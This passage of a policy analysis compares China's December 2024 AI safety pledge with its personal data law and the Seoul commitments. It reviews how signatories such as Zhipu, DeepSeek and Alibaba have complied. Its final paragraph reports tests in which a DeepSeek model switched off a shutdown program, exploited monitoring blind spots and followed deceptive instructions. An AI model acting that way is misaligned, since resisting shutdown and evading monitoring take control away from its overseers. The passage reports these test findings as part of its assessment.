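**State bodies.** The law formally applies to state bodies, which must stay within their legal powers. They need not tell people how their data is used if doing so would impede official work. If they break the rules, a higher state body or the responsible regulator orders them to correct the problem. Li and Chen find that the gap between the two laws is smaller on paper than it first appears, since the GDPR also makes allowances for public tasks. The GDPR does not cover police work on crime at all. The two laws differ more in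 who can enforce them. DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021), an analysis of the first draft, called the application to state bodies "largely aspirational" and noted that lawsuits against Chinese officials seldom succeed. Creemers (2022), in *China's emerging data protection framework*, similarly sees a resemblance to foreign laws but no meaningful constraint on the state.

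A smaller change is that the Chinese law does not require a company to consult anyone after an impact assessment. Under the GDPR, a company that finds a high risk and has not reduced it must consult the regulator before going ahead. The Chinese law requires the company to keep its assessment for three years, and officials who discover a serious risk themselves can choose to summon the company's head or order an audit.

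The drafters also gave companies some duties that are not in the GDPR. Companies may not use algorithms to charge people unreasonably different prices, a practice that had angered Chinese consumers. The largest platforms must set up an independent body made up mainly of outsiders to supervise how they protect personal data. So the drafters accepted independent oversight within large companies, but they did not give the regulator the independence that the GDPR demands.

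### Transplant, adaptation or continuation

Scholars and commentators agree about most of these provisions but disagree about how to describe the whole.

IPS Journal's *A Chinese law made in Europe* represents the view that China's personal data law is a transplant from Europe. It finds virtually identical wording in the Chinese law and the GDPR, and quotes Han Xinhua, a Chinese law professor, who says the GDPR very much inspired the Chinese law. This view explains the law's text well but explains little about how officials apply it.

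Wang and Ding (2021), in *On the Highlights, Characteristics and Application of Personal Information Protection Law*, place more weight on continuity. They accept that the law absorbed foreign experience, but treat China's Civil Code as its foundation. China had already made some misuse of personal data a crime in 2009, added consumer protections in 2013 and included further rules in its Cybersecurity Law of 2016. But Li and Chen think that the Cybersecurity Law's rights to correct and delete data, and its rule on reporting leaks, imitated the GDPR. If they are right, a drafter who copied those provisions in 2021 would have been both continuing Chinese law and borrowing from Europe.

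Li and Chen favour adaptation, comparing China to a spacecraft that uses a planet's gravity to gain speed and then travels elsewhere. In their view, the GDPR saved Chinese drafters time by giving them a respected and technically mature template. Over the longer term, they expect China's pursuit of "cyber sovereignty", meaning state control over the country's networks and data, to pull the law away from the European model.

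The evidence on enforcement partly supports Li and Chen. By 2024 they could find only one major fine, against the taxi-hailing company Didi, and it rested only partly on the data law. Regulators had issued little guidance on individual rights, so courts were working out the meaning case by case. A later draft rule would require large platforms to keep personal data in state-vetted data centres, according to Geopolitechs' *China drafts rule requiring big tech to store personal data*. But China relaxed some export rules in March 2024, which seems to point the other way. Li and Chen attribute that change to China's economic and diplomatic aims and call it "selective alignment". Their theory is hard to test if both stricter and looser rules fit it.

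### Checking the AI pledge against the data law

The data law suggests that Chinese drafters will adopt foreign vocabulary and general corporate duties but drop independent oversight and limits on the state. The AI pledge fits this pattern less closely than it first appears to, although it does keep ordinary duties and leave out the outside evaluators in the Seoul commitments.

| Data law | December 2024 pledge | Match |
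|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate duties carried over | A responsible leader, testing, data protection, disclosure | Yes |
| Domestic concerns added, such as unfair pricing | Open-source releases, tests in five sectors | Yes |
| Automatic step after a high-risk finding removed | No stated consequence for a failed test | Yes |
| Independent regulator replaced by the CAC | The Seoul commitments create no regulator | Cannot be tested |
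| Weak enforcement against state bodies | The Seoul commitments set no limits on governments | Cannot be tested |
| Outside supervision of large companies added | No outside evaluators | No |

The last row matters most. Seoul's outside evaluators would have checked companies, and the data law shows that Chinese legislators are willing to impose such checks. They also set a higher maximum fine, in percentage terms, than the EU did and left out the broad "legitimate interests" basis. A general Chinese habit of weakening foreign rules therefore cannot explain the pledge's gaps. A better explanation is that AIIA needed seventeen companies to agree to the pledge, whereas a legislature can impose duties on companies.

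The matches in the first three rows do not show that AIIA borrowed from Seoul, because a drafter following ordinary security practice could have written much the same text. The data law shows what drafters changed after borrowing, so it is little help in deciding whether AIIA borrowed.

The law may itself be a source for the pledge. It already required companies to encrypt personal data where appropriate, restrict staff access to it and prepare for security incidents. Companies that handle large amounts must also appoint someone responsible for protecting it. The pledge contains similar promises, which AIIA could have taken from Chinese law without consulting any Western AI document. Some of these legal duties have close European counterparts, so a clause taken from Chinese law may still have foreign origins.

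### Limits of the comparison

The data law has successive drafts and official explanations, while the pledge has no public drafting record. But even the law's record is incomplete. In a 2022 article on the constitutional basis of data rights, Zhang Xiang of Peking University observes that legislators added the words "according to the Constitution" to the third draft without fully explaining why. Since even a national statute's record has such gaps, the lack of a public record for an industry pledge is unsurprising and is not evidence of hidden borrowing.

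Commercial pressure differed too. The GDPR can bind a Chinese company that serves people in Europe, which gave such companies a practical reason to want similar rules at home. Li and Chen doubt that this pressure did much to produce the Chinese law, because China exported few digital services to the EU and had no realistic prospect of EU approval for free data transfers. The Seoul commitments created no comparable pressure, because a Chinese developer that ignored them faced no fine and lost no access to a foreign market.

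## What the companies have done since signing

Nobody has published a drafting record of the December 2024 pledge, but the companies have had almost two years to act on it. A company that meant to limit frontier risks should by now have tested its models for dangerous capabilities and published the thresholds at which it would withhold a model. A company that took 安全 to mean content security would have filed its chatbots with regulators and tested their answers. If the companies signed mainly for appearance, they would have done little that the law did not already require.

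Chinese law requires developers to file public chatbots with regulators, so a filing is not evidence of how a company understood its pledge. Thresholds and dangerous-capability tests are better evidence because they are voluntary. A company that has not published any may have skipped the work or kept it private.

### Whether DeepSeek missed a second round

In 2025 AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", the revision launched in Shanghai that July. If so, China's best-known developer did not sign the revision, which was slightly stronger than the vague pledge it had signed earlier.

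The rival account is that the July document was a plan for AIIA's future work, and that no company had yet had the chance to sign it. On this account, DeepSeek and other large companies had also just disclosed, seven months after signing the first pledge, how they had carried it out.

The document supports the rival account on the main point. Its preamble names CnAISDA's members as the ones launching it, and the eight known members are universities, research institutes and think tanks. CAICT's notice lists no companies at all, so DeepSeek was not left off a list that named others. AI Frontiers describes the July text as the earlier commitments "reiterated under the CnAISDA umbrella", which sounds more like the organisers reissuing a document than companies signing a new one.

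CAICT promised to put the framework into practice with 签署企业 ("signing companies"). It most likely meant the companies that had signed in December, including DeepSeek, but it could have meant a new group that had agreed to the revision. Unless a list of companies that agreed to the revision turns up, DeepSeek's absence is not evidence that it withdrew or refused.

The July 2025 disclosures are harder to assess because the rival account gives no details of what the companies reported. The fifth commitment is to disclose what they do to manage safety, so reporting on their progress would count as keeping it. But a company could satisfy it by announcing that it has a safety team, without revealing whether it tests its models' ability to help with biological weapons. CAICT's notice doesn't describe what signatories had sent in by the March deadline either. It lists disclosure and testing among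 the next steps, so the organisers evidently thought there was more to do.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments are a clearer test because signatories agreed to publish a framework by a fixed date. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Three Chinese companies had signed by about then: Zhipu AI in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI around the Paris summit. None was as large as Alibaba or Tencent, though the Carnegie Endowment ranked Zhipu third in China's business market for language models.

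Sources conflict over whether Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, reported in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2025) that Zhipu had published a framework and was still implementing it. A month later, METR listed twelve developers with published policies, none of them Chinese. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) contradicts the 2025 assessment, stating that Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published frameworks.

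The later finding is more credible, since it agrees with METR's. The 2025 assessment also relied partly on companies' own accounts. For example, it rated xAI's framework as substantially implemented based on xAI's survey response. If Zhipu's rating also came from a survey, the institute may have counted an internal policy as a published one. The guidance that Zhipu and Concordia AI published in November 2026 only makes recommendations, so it doesn't take the place of a published policy.

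Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI therefore appear to have missed the central promise they made to foreign governments, as do some signatories from other countries. Sixteen developers signed in Seoul. MiniMax, 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic joined later, according to MLex, bringing the total to at least 20. Even if all twelve developers on METR's list were signatories, at least eight signatories had no policy on it, and only three of those were Chinese. One of the others was Mistral, a French company that signed in Seoul. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish a full framework.

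DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published frameworks. This breaks no promise, because neither company signed the Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge doesn't require a framework.

### Published test results

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted how often Chinese developers publish safety results. It reviewed 857 models that nine companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review, the results were:

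| | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result published for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Thirteen releases are in neither the first row nor the last. They presumably had some safety disclosure but no result that the researchers could match to the model. The nine releases in the second row are included in the 31.

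Seven of the nine companies, all but Moonshot and StepFun, signed the December 2024 pledge. But the count begins more than three years before the pledge, and the published summary does not break down the releases by year, so it can't show whether signatories became more open after signing. SemiAnalysis also reviewed only Chinese companies, so the figures alone do not show that Western companies do better.

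SemiAnalysis's researchers accepted that companies could have tested in private, so 3.6 per cent is the lowest possible share of releases that had a safety test. The true share is certainly higher, because the developers of hundreds of filed chatbots ran content tests and sent the results only to the regulator.

This argument is much weaker for dangerous capabilities. Filing doesn't require companies to test models for help with weapons or for loss of control. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan has said China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". A company may run such tests voluntarily, but the law gives no reason to assume that it does.

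A company that publishes no test results doesn't break the pledge, because it could describe a model's functions, limitations and risks, as the fifth commitment requires, without releasing a score.

### What CAICT and the police have checked

CAICT has tested some of the signatories' models itself. In July 2025, seven months after the signatories promised to test models before release, it published safety assessments of nine models from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one of the 15 as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

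ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, describes these as detailed assessments of models that write code. A high rating in them does not necessarily mean that a model could help cause a catastrophe. The assessments may not have required the developers' cooperation, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all publish the weights of many of their models.

CAICT's other findings mostly concern content. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found sensitive material in 6 per cent of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 and called this a "new type of content security risk". It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model produced 200 per cent more harmful content when testers tried to manipulate it. CAICT did not name that model, and it has anonymised most of its results. This protects companies that cooperate, but customers can't use the results to choose a safer product, and outsiders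 can't tell which signatories kept their commitments.

In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for another round of tests in June and July, with certificates and published results. The tests included coding models, smartphones with AI features and the platforms that companies use to develop models. CAICT had promised this sort of testing after the Shanghai launch, and it suits companies that want to reassure buyers. The ministry-led benchmark that opened for recruitment in July 2026 has a similar focus, and Chen lists data leaks and hallucinations among the concerns.

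In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, published the results of a year of inspections of registered AI services. More than 60 per cent of the companies inspected had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, according to *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026). More than 200 services had not implemented the state's scheme for classifying and protecting computer systems.

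The bureau named no companies and did not say how many it had inspected, so it is unclear how many were signatories. But the findings complicate the content-security reading in one respect. Many registered services had been through official checks and still fell short on data, which is covered by law as well as by the third commitment. If companies break binding rules this often, the lack of a safety framework is poor evidence that they take frontier risk especially lightly.

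### How Western companies score

The Future of Life Institute's index allows a direct but rough comparison. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The table gives overall grades and grades in four of the six categories.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
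| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu AI | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D- |

All three Chinese companies failed the risk assessment category, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing. Zhipu and Alibaba scored better than Meta and xAI in the current harms category, which includes benchmarks of how safely models answer, along with privacy, watermarks and military use.

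That pattern is roughly what the content-security reading predicts. The two companies did best on a category that includes the safety of a model's answers, and failed the one about whether it has dangerous abilities. The reviewers' comments also support this reading. They thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership, and called deferring entirely to the government's guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. DeepSeek fits this reading less well because it got a D- for current harms.

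The index also contains some evidence that companies are doing what they pledged. The institute credits Zhipu with meaningful preparations for responding to incidents, which corresponds to the fourth commitment, and Alibaba with dividing safety work between its Qwen team and its security team, which corresponds to the first. Both practices may well have been in place before December 2024.

The grades partly measure openness, because the institute relied on public information and a voluntary survey. It acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not return the survey, and they received the four lowest scores. But not returning the survey doesn't fully explain the low scores, since Zhipu responded and finished only one hundredth of a point above Alibaba. The institute also gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation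 so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by Western habits of disclosure.

Western companies have kept their own promises unevenly. In 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all made the White House commitments, which included outside red-teaming and public reports on what models can do. Three years later, their grades for information sharing ranged from B+ to D+, and Meta trailed the other three on risk assessment. The grades cover more than the White House promises, but the spread suggests that companies acted quite differently after making the same commitments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, but companies disclose so little about this that the institute did not try to grade their spending on it.

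Publishing a framework has not guaranteed strong safeguards or lasting commitments either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found that even the best companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. By mid-2026 the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group. xAI has no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. Its framework received a D, barely better than the D- that Zhipu and Alibaba received without publishing one.

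The leading American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish far more about dangerous-capability tests than the Chinese companies do, and have thresholds that outsiders can at least criticise. But xAI and Mistral are as far behind as the Chinese companies, so weak compliance by a Chinese signatory does not by itself show that it understood safety in a distinctively Chinese way.

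### Two Chinese models in 2026

The best evidence of a sincere frontier commitment is Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3, which happened after the index stopped collecting evidence. On 14 August 2026, Zhipu announced that it would delay publishing the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards.

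Zhipu's own tests showed that the danger was real. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 869 harder tasks, which required a model to exploit a flaw, it succeeded at 130 within six hours, compared with 39 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes the improvement to training after the base model was complete and says that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". Only the speed can have been a surprise, since Axios reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities.

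Delaying a finished model has drawbacks for a company, and no known Chinese rule required Zhipu to do it. The delay is also the clearest public example of a signatory doing what the pledge's clause on safety measures for open-source models calls for, though Zhipu may not have had the clause in mind.

Zhipu had not announced in advance what score would trigger a delay, and the model card gives capability scores without any risk limits or safeguard results. Zhipu's comparison shows DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 83.3 per cent on CyberGym, about one point below Zhipu's own model. Without an agreed threshold, nobody can say whether DeepSeek's model called for the same caution.

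The restriction also ended after two weeks, when Zhipu published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not then control how people modified the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

Open weights help accountability by letting outsiders test a model even when its developer publishes little. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated GLM-5.2's capabilities, security and safeguards. In October 2026 a Chinese AI safety group published tests of DeepSeek's latest model. The group found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). DeepSeek may therefore be doing more safety work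 than its failing grade suggests.

But AsiaOne also reports that the model could still switch off a shutdown program, exploit blind spots in monitoring and carry out deceptive instructions over long tasks. These are examples of the "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents that DeepSeek promised to research in December 2024.
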